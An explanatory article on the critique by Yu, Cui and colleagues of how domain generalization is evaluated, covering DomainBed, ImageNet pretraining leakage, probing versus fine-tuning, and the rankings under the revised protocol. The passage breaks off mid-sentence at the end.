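# The critique of domain generalization evaluation by Peng Cui's group (CVPR 2024)

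## What is domain generalization, and how was it being tested?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine learning model on several kinds of data, called domains, so that it works on a kind it has never seen. The data in a domain share a style, source or setting. A common test uses PACS, a collection of 9,991 images of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train an image classifier on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, then count how many images it labels correctly in the test domain, the sketches. Random guessing would be right one time in seven, while a well-tuned standard network is right about 79% of the time.

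In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that such a score does not measure only what the network learned from the three training styles. The network usually starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers can use the test score to choose its settings. Either practice may give the network information about the supposedly unseen domain.

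Domain generalization research aims at out-of-distribution generalization, meaning good performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. This matters in practice because medical systems trained in one hospital often do worse in another, and self-driving cars have trouble with unfamiliar light and weather.

### The task

Yu and colleagues define the task with $M$ training domains $S_1, \dots, S_M$. Domain $S_j$ holds $n_j$ labelled examples $(x_i^{(j)}, y_i^{(j)})$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ its category, and these examples come from a probability distribution $P_j(X,Y)$. The test domain has its own distribution $P_{te}$. The goal is to find a function $f$ that solves

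$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}\,[\,l(f(x),y)\,]$$

where the loss $l$ is a penalty for wrong predictions. In words, $f$ should make the smallest possible average error on the unseen domain. With sketches held out of PACS, $M$ is 3 and $P_{te}$ is the distribution of sketches.

Nobody can carry out this minimization directly, because the training data contain nothing from $P_{te}$. An algorithm has to rest on an assumption about what stays constant from domain to domain (a dog's outline, say, but not its colouring). The plainest approach, empirical risk minimization or ERM, ignores the boundaries between domains and minimizes the average loss over all the training examples pooled together:

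$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} l\big(f(x_i^{(j)}),\,y_i^{(j)}\big), \qquad n=\sum_{j=1}^{M} n_j$$

Specialised algorithms add to this. CORAL, for example, trains the network to match the mean and covariance of its internal features across the training domains.

Yu and colleagues point out that the definition leaves two things open. It does not specify how $f$ is initialized, so a network pretrained on a million other images counts the same as one with random weights. It also has only one $P_{te}$, so a researcher may train and tune a separate model for each test domain, although a model in real use would meet many domains. Both gaps matter because any leak of test information makes a domain generalization test more like domain adaptation, an easier problem in which the learner receives unlabelled examples from the test domain.

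### The datasets

Six image datasets carry most of the argument.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Categories | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | 7 | style |
| VLCS | Pascal VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | 10,729 | 5 | source of the photos |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 | style |
| TerraIncognita | four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 | place and camera view |
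| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 586,575 | 345 | style |
| NICO++ (part used by Yu and colleagues) | autumn, rock, dim, grass, outdoor, water | 88,866 | 60 | background and context |

VLCS, TerraIncognita and NICO++ consist entirely of photographs, and the other three datasets each include at least one photographic domain. The objection to ImageNet pretraining is based largely on this fact.

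PACS was designed to be a harder test than earlier benchmarks. In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) showed that a simple network fine-tuned on several photo collections did about as well as purpose-built methods, or better, on the benchmarks of the time. They therefore assembled domains that differed more from one another, and confirmed with a measure of statistical divergence that the shift in PACS was much larger than in VLCS. They also had a practical reason to include sketches. Researchers who need more photographs can collect them, but there may be too few sketches, or paintings in a given style, to train on.

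Four domains is still very few. In *NICO++*, the paper that introduced the last dataset in the table, Zhang, He and colleagues call testing on one domain at a time a compromise forced by this shortage. They already recommend several test domains for each trained model. Their full dataset has 232,400 photographs in 80 categories, with ten domains shared by all the categories. The paper comes from the same Tsinghua group as the critique.

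### Pretraining, linear probing and fine-tuning

In a typical image classifier, a feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer turns that list into a score for each category. Pretraining means first training the network on another, larger dataset, so that the extractor already responds to useful shapes and textures when training on PACS begins. In supervised pretraining on ImageNet, the network learns to predict ImageNet's category labels. Training from scratch skips pretraining and starts from random weights.

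PACS is too small to train a deep network from scratch, and the baseline that Li and colleagues published with it in 2017 already used weights pretrained on ImageNet. Later researchers also started from ImageNet weights so that their results would be comparable, but they moved from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then to ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

Researchers commonly use a pretrained network in one of two ways. In linear probing, they freeze the feature extractor and train only the last layer on the new data. In fine-tuning, they train all the weights. Linear probing therefore relies more on what the network learned from ImageNet, while fine-tuning makes more use of the new training domains. Yu and colleagues compared the two on PACS, using a supervised ResNet-50 with photographs, paintings and cartoons as the training domains and sketches as the test domain. Accuracy was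 45.9% with linear probing and 77.1% with fine-tuning.

### The DomainBed protocol

Until 2020, researchers compared algorithms that had been tested with different networks and datasets, and many papers did not state how the settings were chosen. To fix this, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark and codebase that became the standard. It covers the first five datasets in the table above and two synthetic sets of handwritten digits, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST.

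For PACS with sketches held out, the protocol runs as follows.

1. Split every domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). The large parts of photographs, paintings and cartoons are the training data.
2. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with a new one for the seven PACS categories, and fine-tune the network. Random crops, flips and colour changes vary the training images.
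3. Do this 20 times, each time with a fresh random draw of the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not itself adjust.
4. Choose one of the 20 models by a stated selection rule, and record its accuracy on the large part of the sketches.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with three random seeds, drawing new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, and report the mean and its standard error.

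That makes 60 trained models for one algorithm and one test domain. Each of the four PACS domains serves in turn as the test domain, so a full PACS result for one algorithm requires 240 models.

The result then depends on step 4, for which DomainBed implements three selection rules. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on the small held-back parts of the training domains, here photographs, paintings and cartoons. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation hides each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and picks the hyperparameters that do best on average on the hidden domains. This is separate from holding out sketches for the final test. Oracle model selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on the small part of the test domain.

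Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark because it requires access to the test domain. They include it for comparison but count only the final state of each of the 20 models, so nobody can stop training when the test score peaks. The ERM figures below come from the revised text they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021.

| Accuracy of ERM (%) | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
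|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |

Oracle selection raised the average by 2.1 points over training-domain validation, but about nine-tenths of that gain came from two datasets, TerraIncognita (up 6.9 points) and Colored MNIST (up 6.3). PACS rose by 1.2 points, and OfficeHome fell slightly. Yu and colleagues leave TerraIncognita and Colored MNIST out of their own rankings, so the measured advantage of a restricted oracle for ERM is small on the DomainBed datasets they do rank. An unrestricted oracle could gain more. Researchers also still choose the ranges that the random search draws from, and Yu and colleagues think this could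 let test scores influence the result even under DomainBed.

### What DomainBed found

The main finding of 2020 was that, under equal conditions, none of the eight specialised algorithms in the first release beat the average of well-tuned ERM by more than one point, whichever selection rule was used. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best competitor, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. The 2021 text extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms, with similar results. ERM averaged 66.6% and CORAL 67.5%, and no method showed a statistically significant improvement over ERM.

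The test conditions had made a difference to reported results. For example, RSC, an algorithm that repeatedly discards the network's most active features during training, averaged 87.8% on PACS in its original paper but 85.2% in DomainBed, just below ERM at 85.5%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited this result to their datasets, networks and search budget, and acknowledged that a better implementation of some method might still do better. They also questioned the datasets. They remarked that someone who needs to classify cartoons would do best to label a few cartoons, and suggested that medical images from different hospitals might make a more useful test.

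To explain ERM's strength, they pointed to the pretrained network. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy on PACS from 79.1% to 85.5%, a much larger gain than any specialised algorithm achieved over ERM. They hypothesized that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on domain generalization scores. If so, pretraining determines much of a model's PACS score before it trains on PACS, which bears directly on the later critique.

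The protocol is still in use. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) follows it, using 20 hyperparameter sets, three seeds, training-domain validation and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, but freezes the feature extractor. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same selection rule and the same kind of network on DomainBed's five non-MNIST datasets. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which also freezes the pretrained network, ERM scores 93.2% on PACS photographs and 37.6% on sketches. The paper's explanation is that the photographs resemble ImageNet, so the choice of training method hardly matters for them.

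### The authors and the two versions

Six computer science researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote the critique: Han Yu (first author), Xingxuan Zhang, Renzhe Xu, Jiashuo Liu, Yue He and Peng Cui (corresponding author). Much of Cui's research is on stable learning, which aims to build models that still predict reliably when the data shift. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the problem. If most training pictures of dogs show them in water, a network may treat water as evidence of a dog, and then fail on a dog indoors or a cat in a pool. The paper's method gives the training images different weights so that features such as "dog" and "water" no longer occur together more often than chance. Such research needs to establish whether a good test score comes from the training method or from something else,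 and the group had itself used PACS and VLCS to show that its method worked.

The first version of the critique dates from May 2023, and Yu and colleagues published a revised version in June 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They first advised against using any pretrained weights in evaluation, but in the CVPR version they also accept self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from images without their labels. The reported results on PACS sketches with ResNet-50 also rose between versions, from 43.3% to 45.9% for linear probing and from 72.7% to 77.1% for fine-tuning.

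## Does ImageNet pretraining give away the test domain?

Yu and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning to find out how much of a test score comes from ImageNet pretraining. Their argument has four steps.

1. Probing relies more on the ImageNet features, and fine-tuning more on the training domains.
2. With enough training data, fine-tuning normally does better.
3. If probing still wins on an unseen domain, the score there comes mostly from ImageNet and not from the training domains.
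4. ImageNet could only help this much if it resembled the test domain, so the domain was not really unseen.

Cui's group worries that ImageNet pretraining makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. An algorithm could outrank one that learns more from the training domains just by making better use of ImageNet features.

### Where probing wins

The results below are for a ResNet-50 with supervised ImageNet pretraining, trained with ERM. The figures for DomainNet and NICO++ come from the appendix.

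| Dataset | Probing, average (%) | Fine-tuning, average (%) | Test domains where probing wins (margin in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 67.3 | 85.3 | photo (0.3) |
| VLCS | 76.0 | 77.1 | Pascal VOC (3.7), Caltech101 (0.5) |
| OfficeHome | 67.9 | 65.5 | art (2.9), product (3.8), real (4.0) |
| TerraIncognita | 37.6 | 48.1 | location L38 (0.2) |
| DomainNet | 32.6 | 41.5 | real (2.9) |
| NICO++ | 74.1 | 76.1 | grass (0.6), outdoor (0.3) |

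Probing beats fine-tuning in 10 of the 28 test domains, but has the higher average only on OfficeHome. In five of the ten, the margin is 2.9 points or more, such as 61.9% against 59.0% on DomainNet's "real" photographs. In the other five, it is 0.6 points or less, and some of these margins are within the error bars, as at TerraIncognita's L38, where probing scored 43.4 ± 5.4 and fine-tuning 43.2 ± 2.4.

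Three of the wins also appear only in the CVPR version. In the first version, Yu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning won on both NICO++ domains listed above, and on OfficeHome's product images by 77.0% to 75.8%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that test performance "under many settings" comes mostly from the pretrained weights. The table supports this for some photographic domains but not for drawings. Probing reaches 97.7% on PACS photographs, which is remarkable given that only the last layer was trained on PACS. It does badly on drawings, with 53.8% against 80.4% on PACS cartoons and 3.4% against 12.6% on DomainNet's quickdraw doodles.

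ImageNet pretraining does not necessarily give away the test domain when the test images are photographs. Yu and colleagues count TerraIncognita among the datasets that resemble ImageNet, yet fine-tuning beat probing there by 19.5 points at location L43 and by 16.9 at L100.

### Freezing layers and measuring distance

Yu and colleagues also tested intermediate steps between probing and full fine-tuning. They divided ResNet-50 into four blocks and fine-tuned it with the first one, two or three blocks frozen. Test accuracy rose as they froze more blocks, which they take as further evidence that the accuracy came from the pretrained weights.

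However, they ran this experiment on only four domains: Pascal VOC, OfficeHome's art and real, and DomainNet's real. Probing already beat fine-tuning on all four, so the experiment shows that the advantage builds up gradually, but not how common it is.

A more informative check compares the size of the advantage with the distance between the test domain and ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured distance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in two sets of images:

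$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. They set this against the relative gap between the two methods:

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{LP}-\text{Acc}_{FT}}{\text{Acc}_{FT}}$$

For OfficeHome's art domain, the relative gap is $(64.0-61.1)/61.1 = 0.047$, so probing was 4.7% better. The table lists the eight measured domains in order of distance from ImageNet, nearest first.

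| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome real | 56.96 | +0.054 |
| OfficeHome art | 62.22 | +0.047 |
| OfficeHome product | 78.26 | +0.051 |
| OfficeHome clipart | 92.33 | −0.017 |
| PACS photo | 103.75 | +0.004 |
| PACS art painting | 128.07 | −0.167 |
| PACS cartoon | 148.52 | −0.331 |
| PACS sketch | 209.68 | −0.405 |

Within PACS, probing does worse the further a domain is from ImageNet, as measured by FID. Within OfficeHome, art and product break this pattern. No single FID value separates wins from losses across the two datasets, because probing wins on PACS photographs but loses on OfficeHome clipart, which is closer to ImageNet.

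The overall trend is still clear and is the best support in the main text for the fourth step of the argument, but it is based on only eight domains from two datasets. Yu and colleagues give no FID values for VLCS or TerraIncognita. Those values would show whether FID can explain why probing does well on some photographs and badly on others.

### The remedy, and how the advice changed

In the first version, Yu and colleagues advised against using any pretrained weights, on the principle that the model should learn only from the training domains. They accepted that people building real systems would keep using pretraining because it raises accuracy.

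Yu and colleagues still call training from scratch the safest choice in the CVPR version, but they now give two reasons against requiring it. Most practitioners start from pretrained models, so testing without them may have little bearing on real use. The requirement would also rule out small datasets such as PACS and VLCS.

They therefore looked for a kind of pretraining that leaks less about the test domain. Using a different network did not help, since probing still had the higher average on OfficeHome with both the smaller ResNet-18 and the larger ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They had more success changing the pretraining method. They tried MoCo and SimCLR, two families of self-supervised methods that train a network to recognize altered copies of the same image.

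| Pretraining | Network | Probing on OfficeHome (%) | Fine-tuning on OfficeHome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-18 | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Supervised | ViT-B/16 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| MoCo-v2 | ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 11.8 | 34.2 |
| SimCLR-v2 | ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| MoCo-v3 | ViT-B/16 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

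With self-supervised weights, fine-tuning won in every domain of OfficeHome, PACS, VLCS, DomainNet and NICO++, though Yu and colleagues tried only MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 on the last two. They attribute the difference to the absence of labels in self-supervised pretraining. Their Recommendation 1 is therefore that algorithms "should adopt self-supervised pretrained weights or random weights" when researchers compare them.

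The appendix's TerraIncognita results for MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 appear to be an error. They repeat the VLCS results, with the same averages and figures for L43, L46 and L100, including an implausible 97.6% for probing at L46, so they provide no evidence about TerraIncognita.

### Another reason for probing to win

The third step of the argument is that if probing outperforms fine-tuning, the training domains probably contributed little. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, which is that fine-tuning can damage good features.

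They analyse a simple network $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, in which the matrix $B$ extracts features and the vector $v$ is the last layer. For training examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with squared error, the gradient that changes $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \left(v^\top Bx_i-y_i\right)v\,x_i^\top$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $x_i^\top u=0$ for all $i$, so training never changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs similar to the training data but not those of very different inputs. The last layer adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

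For example, suppose the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, and pretraining has supplied the feature $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, which only needs to be doubled. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number $v$ that starts at 0, and every training input has $x_2=0$.

Probing changes only $v$, which settles at 2, and the model is then correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, they end at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$, while $b_2$ stays at 1. The fine-tuned model has zero training error, but it returns 1.25 instead of 2 for an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$.

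Kumar and colleagues prove that in this linear setting, as the pretrained features become close to perfect, probing's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. The proof covers every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. It assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the test data differ substantially from the training data.

Their experiments with real networks mostly fit the theory. On data like the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and probing 82.9%. On ten out-of-distribution test sets, probing did better, averaging 66.2% against 59.3% for fine-tuning. It was more accurate on eight of the ten, and the two exceptions were datasets designed to replicate the training data closely. Choosing both methods' settings on out-of-distribution data narrowed the difference to 67.1% against 61.3%.

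The first version of the critique cites this work by Kumar and colleagues as further proof that good use of pretrained weights can matter more to test accuracy than true out-of-distribution generalization. Yu and colleagues object only to its purpose, which is to get the most out of pretrained models. They want a test that measures what a model learned from its training domains.

The theory supports Yu and colleagues in one respect. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretraining data include inputs like those in both the training and the test data, which is close to what Yu and colleagues call leakage.

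But another result weakens the third step. When Kumar and colleagues trained the last layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network, out-of-distribution accuracy rose to 68.9%, higher than with either other method. The training data could therefore improve the features, but ordinary fine-tuning had hidden this by starting from a random last layer. When probing beats ordinary fine-tuning, it shows that fine-tuning lost something valuable from pretraining, but it doesn't measure how much the training domains could contribute.

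### When probing loses

The remedy relies on the reverse inference, that leakage is low if linear probing does worse than fine-tuning. This inference is even weaker, because probing can also do worse when the features are poor, or when they are good but a single linear layer cannot separate the categories.

Kumar and colleagues found that probing can either beat or lose to fine-tuning when pretraining uses no labels. In Living-17, one of their tests, a model identifies the type of animal in a picture, and the subtypes change between training and testing, for instance from black bears and sloth bears to brown bears and polar bears. With MoCo-v2 weights, probing scored 82.2% on the new subtypes and fine-tuning 77.8%. With a weaker checkpoint of the original MoCo, probing scored 66% and fine-tuning 71%. Since labels played no part in pretraining either network, the quality of the features decided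 the result.

MoCo-v2 is also one of the methods with which Yu and colleagues found that probing never gave the best results. The datasets differ, and Living-17 is unusually favourable to ImageNet weights because its images come from ImageNet. How the last layer was trained may also matter. For probing, Kumar and colleagues fitted a regularized logistic regression on most datasets. On ImageNet, they used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.1 for probing and 0.0001 to 0.001 for fine-tuning.

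Yu and colleagues followed DomainBed's procedure for both probing and fine-tuning, with learning rates between 0.00001 and about 0.0003. These ranges are not strictly comparable, since the effect of a learning rate depends on the optimizer, but some of the probes may have finished training well short of their best accuracy. The most suspicious case is SimCLR-v2, which scored 25.5% on PACS with probing, not far above the 14% expected from guessing, and 78.2% when they fine-tuned the same weights.

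Supervised ViT-B/16 is the clearest counterexample. Its pretraining used labels, so by the reasoning behind the remedy it should leak as a supervised ResNet-50 does. Probing does win in three of the four OfficeHome domains, but fine-tuning wins in every domain of PACS and VLCS, including PACS photographs (98.6% against 88.6%) and Pascal VOC (77.9% against 66.0%), where probing had won with ResNet-50. The Pascal VOC photographs are equally similar to ImageNet whichever network is used, so whether probing wins depends on the network as well as on any leakage.

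### Three senses of leakage

Part of the difficulty is that "leakage" can mean three things.

- **Test images seen:** the pretraining data contain the test pictures themselves, or near copies. This is contamination in the ordinary sense. The argument of Yu and colleagues does not depend on it.
- **Test-like images seen:** the pretraining data contain many images in the style of the test domain. Any network pretrained on ImageNet has seen plenty of photographs before a researcher holds out the photographs in PACS.
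- **Class labels seen:** pretraining has already taught the network to tell the test categories apart. ImageNet's categories include Labrador retrievers and acoustic guitars, and PACS asks for dogs and guitars.

Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet removes only the labels, so the network still trains on every photograph. For Living-17, the unlabelled pretraining data include the animal subtypes held back for the test, which makes the setup close to domain adaptation.

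Comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch measures pretraining's contribution more directly, because the starting weights change while the algorithm stays the same. In the paper's first version, Yu and colleagues noted that ImageNet weights greatly improved results on DomainNet's real photographs but made little difference on quickdraw, which they took as another sign of leakage. The CVPR appendix allows the same comparison for MoCo-v2. The table gives the change in ERM's accuracy relative to training from scratch.

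| DomainNet test domain | Supervised weights, first version (points) | MoCo-v2 weights, CVPR version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| real | +14.4 | +11.9 |
| painting | +8.8 | +9.3 |
| clipart | +7.3 | +4.2 |
| sketch | +6.4 | +5.8 |
| infograph | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| quickdraw | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The two columns come from separate sets of runs with different settings, so small differences between them mean little, but their patterns are nearly the same. If a large gain on photographs and none on doodles is a sign of leakage, MoCo-v2 weights leak too.

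The benefit of ImageNet's labels varies by dataset. With a fine-tuned ResNet-50, supervised weights beat MoCo-v2 weights by 8.2 points on OfficeHome and 5.0 on NICO++, but by only 1.2 on PACS, 1.1 on DomainNet and 0.2 on VLCS. These differences also reflect how well each pretraining method works in general, so they only roughly measure how much the labels reveal about the test domain. On PACS, DomainNet and VLCS, MoCo-v2 weights keep most of the benefit of ImageNet pretraining.

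## What does the revised protocol change, and which methods win under it?

Information about the test domain can also leak in when researchers use test scores to choose a model's settings. DomainBed's training-domain validation avoids selecting settings directly by test score, but researchers still choose the ranges from which the settings are randomly drawn. Yu and colleagues point out that someone could find settings that do well on the test domain and then search only a narrow range around them. Training-domain validation would then be choosing from a range already narrowed using test scores.

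A full search takes a lot of computation, so a narrow range is not suspicious in itself. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), for example, used a reduced range for this reason. But readers usually cannot tell how researchers chose a range.

### The Fishr example

Fishr trains a network so that its gradients, the signals that update its weights, vary by a similar amount in every training domain. Yu and colleagues note that its main paper gives only results from test-domain validation, also called oracle selection. This is correct for the main comparison, where Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, report an average of 70.8% on DomainBed against 68.7% for ERM, ranking Fishr first. Their appendix gives the results for training-domain validation, where Fishr scores 67.1% against 66.6% for ERM and ranks third.

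The choice of rule accounts for about three-quarters of Fishr's advantage, which falls from 2.1 points to 0.5. Ramé and colleagues published both sets of results and explained why they preferred test-domain selection. Yu and colleagues used the appendix figures in their rankings.

The appendix to *Fishr* also explains how its developers chose the search range and gives test scores for two ranges. This does not prove that they used test scores to choose the range, but it shows how easily people choosing a range can learn how it affects test accuracy.

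### Testing on several domains at once

Yu and colleagues' second recommendation is to evaluate each trained model on several test domains. They reason that finding one setting that suits several domains is harder than finding a separate setting for each.

To measure the effect, they split each of DomainNet and NICO++ into two groups of three domains, trained on one group and tested on the other. They defined leakage as how much higher test accuracy was with oracle selection than with training-domain validation. With $K=1$, they used oracle selection to choose a setting for each test domain separately. With $K=2$ or $K=3$, they chose one setting for two or three domains together and averaged the results over all possible combinations.

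| Test domains | Gain, K = 1 (points) | Gain, K = 2 | Gain, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 (−33%) | 0.72 (−42%) |
| NICO++ autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 (−53%) | 0.10 (−79%) |
| DomainNet quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 (−31%) | 0.53 (−35%) |
| DomainNet clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 (−24%) | 0.04 (−38%) |

The gain fell in all four groups, but it could not have risen. Let $a_d(h)$ be the accuracy in test domain $d$ with setting $h$. Then

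$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K} a_d(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}\max_h a_d(h)$$

The left side is the best average that a single setting can reach, and the right side is the average when each domain gets its own best setting. Suppose one setting scores 80% and 60% in two domains, and another scores 70% and 72%. Choosing the best setting for each domain gives 80% and 72%, an average of 76%, while the best single setting is the second, which averages 71%.

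The same holds from $K=2$ to $K=3$. An average over three domains is also the average of its three pairwise averages, so the best setting for all three cannot score higher than the average of the best scores for each pair. The score under training-domain validation does not depend on $K$.

Arithmetic guarantees that the gain cannot grow, so the experiment measures how much it shrinks. The gain was at most 1.26 points to begin with, and between 47% and 76% of it remained with two test domains.

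The experiment also does not test the narrowed search range that worried Yu and colleagues, because its oracle picks the best test score. A range set once for a whole benchmark already has to suit many test domains, so testing each model on two of them may do little to address that concern.

### The protocol

The CVPR version combines this recommendation with the advice on pretraining.

| | Usual DomainBed practice | Revised protocol |
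|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | ResNet-50 with supervised ImageNet pretraining | ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2, ViT-B/16 with MoCo-v3, or ResNet-50 from scratch |
| Test domains per trained model | one | two on DomainNet and NICO++, one on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome |
| Search | 20 random settings, repeated for three seeds | 10 random settings, with the best one rerun on two more seeds |
| Models for each algorithm and choice of test domains | 60 | 12 |
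| Selection rule | training-domain validation | training-domain validation |

Three of the five datasets still have a single test domain, because they contain only four domains each. Yu and colleagues dropped TerraIncognita because its results fluctuate too much, and the two MNIST datasets because simple data augmentation can solve them. They train from scratch only on the two large datasets, DomainNet and NICO++, for 60,000 steps instead of DomainBed's usual 5,000.

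NICO++ has three pairs of test domains, so the revised protocol takes 36 models to produce a full result for one algorithm. Applying DomainBed's procedure to the dataset's six domains one at a time would take 360. However, the revised protocol searches for hyperparameters only once and reruns the best settings, so its error bars leave out the variation from drawing settings at random. DomainBed's error bars include that variation because it repeats the whole search three times.

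### The new rankings

Yu and colleagues compared ERM with nine specialised algorithms. RSC, CORAL and Fishr have already appeared. Of the others:

- **SWAD** averages a network's weights over many training steps.
- **Mixup** trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- **MMD** makes the distribution of features similar across domains, as CORAL does, but with a different measure of similarity.
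- **SagNet** reduces the network's reliance on style.
- **IRM** looks for features for which the same final layer works best in every domain.
- **GroupDRO** gives more weight to the domains where the model does worst.

The table ranks the ten methods by average accuracy. The scratch column is arithmetic from the paper's detailed tables.

| Method | Supervised ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 from scratch |
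|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Mixup | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GroupDRO | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| IRM | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| MMD | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

SWAD is the clear winner with self-supervised weights. With MoCo-v2, it averages 69.0% against 65.7% for ERM, and with MoCo-v3, it averages 73.8% against 71.8%. It beats ERM on all five datasets with both sets of weights. RSC rises from 7th place to 2nd, while Fishr falls from 3rd to 8th with MoCo-v2 and 6th with MoCo-v3.

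Yu and colleagues take the ranking from scratch as their reference and measure how well each of the others agrees with it. They use the rank correlation

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the scratch ranking is 0.261 for supervised weights, 0.576 for MoCo-v2 and 0.600 for MoCo-v3. This is their main evidence that self-supervised pretraining gives a fairer ranking.

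### How firm are the rankings?

With only ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.648 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and none of the three does. The two higher values would pass a one-sided test, but that would not show that they are significantly higher than 0.261.

The correlations also compare rankings based on five datasets with a from-scratch ranking based on only two, DomainNet and NICO++. When all the rankings are recalculated from the detailed tables using just those two, the correlation falls from 0.576 to 0.49 for MoCo-v2 and rises from 0.600 to about 0.71 for MoCo-v3. CORAL accounts for more than half of the disagreement in the published values, because it ranks 3rd with both kinds of self-supervised weights but 9th from scratch.

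Many of the ranks rest on small differences. With MoCo-v3, the methods in 2nd to 9th place are within 0.8 points of one another, and those in 2nd to 6th are within 0.2. RSC, in second place, leads ERM by only about 0.1 points there, although it leads by 2.1 with MoCo-v2. Fishr's fall in rank also reflects a small change. It was half a point better than ERM under training-domain validation and is now about equal to it, 0.3 points behind with MoCo-v2, level with MoCo-v3, and 0.2 points ahead when trained from scratch.

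The new rankings differ from the supervised one in starting weights, the number of training steps, the learning-rate schedule, the number of test domains on DomainNet and MMD's search range. MMD's rise from 10th to 5th with MoCo-v2 may be due more to the new range than to the new weights, since MMD scored only 23.4% on DomainNet in the old results, against 40.9% for ERM. With MoCo-v3, MMD is last again, mainly because it did very badly on VLCS and NICO++.

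SWAD's lead in the supervised ranking has a similar problem. Its 46.5% on DomainNet comes from Cha and colleagues, who trained for 15,000 steps because they found 5,000 were not enough. ERM's 40.9% comes from DomainBed's shorter runs. When Cha and colleagues trained ERM for 15,000 steps, it reached 44.0%, so longer training accounts for more than half of the 5.6-point gap. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their first version, where they ran both methods for 15,000 steps and got 44.1% for SWAD and 43.0% for ERM.

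The published tables also contain two inconsistencies:

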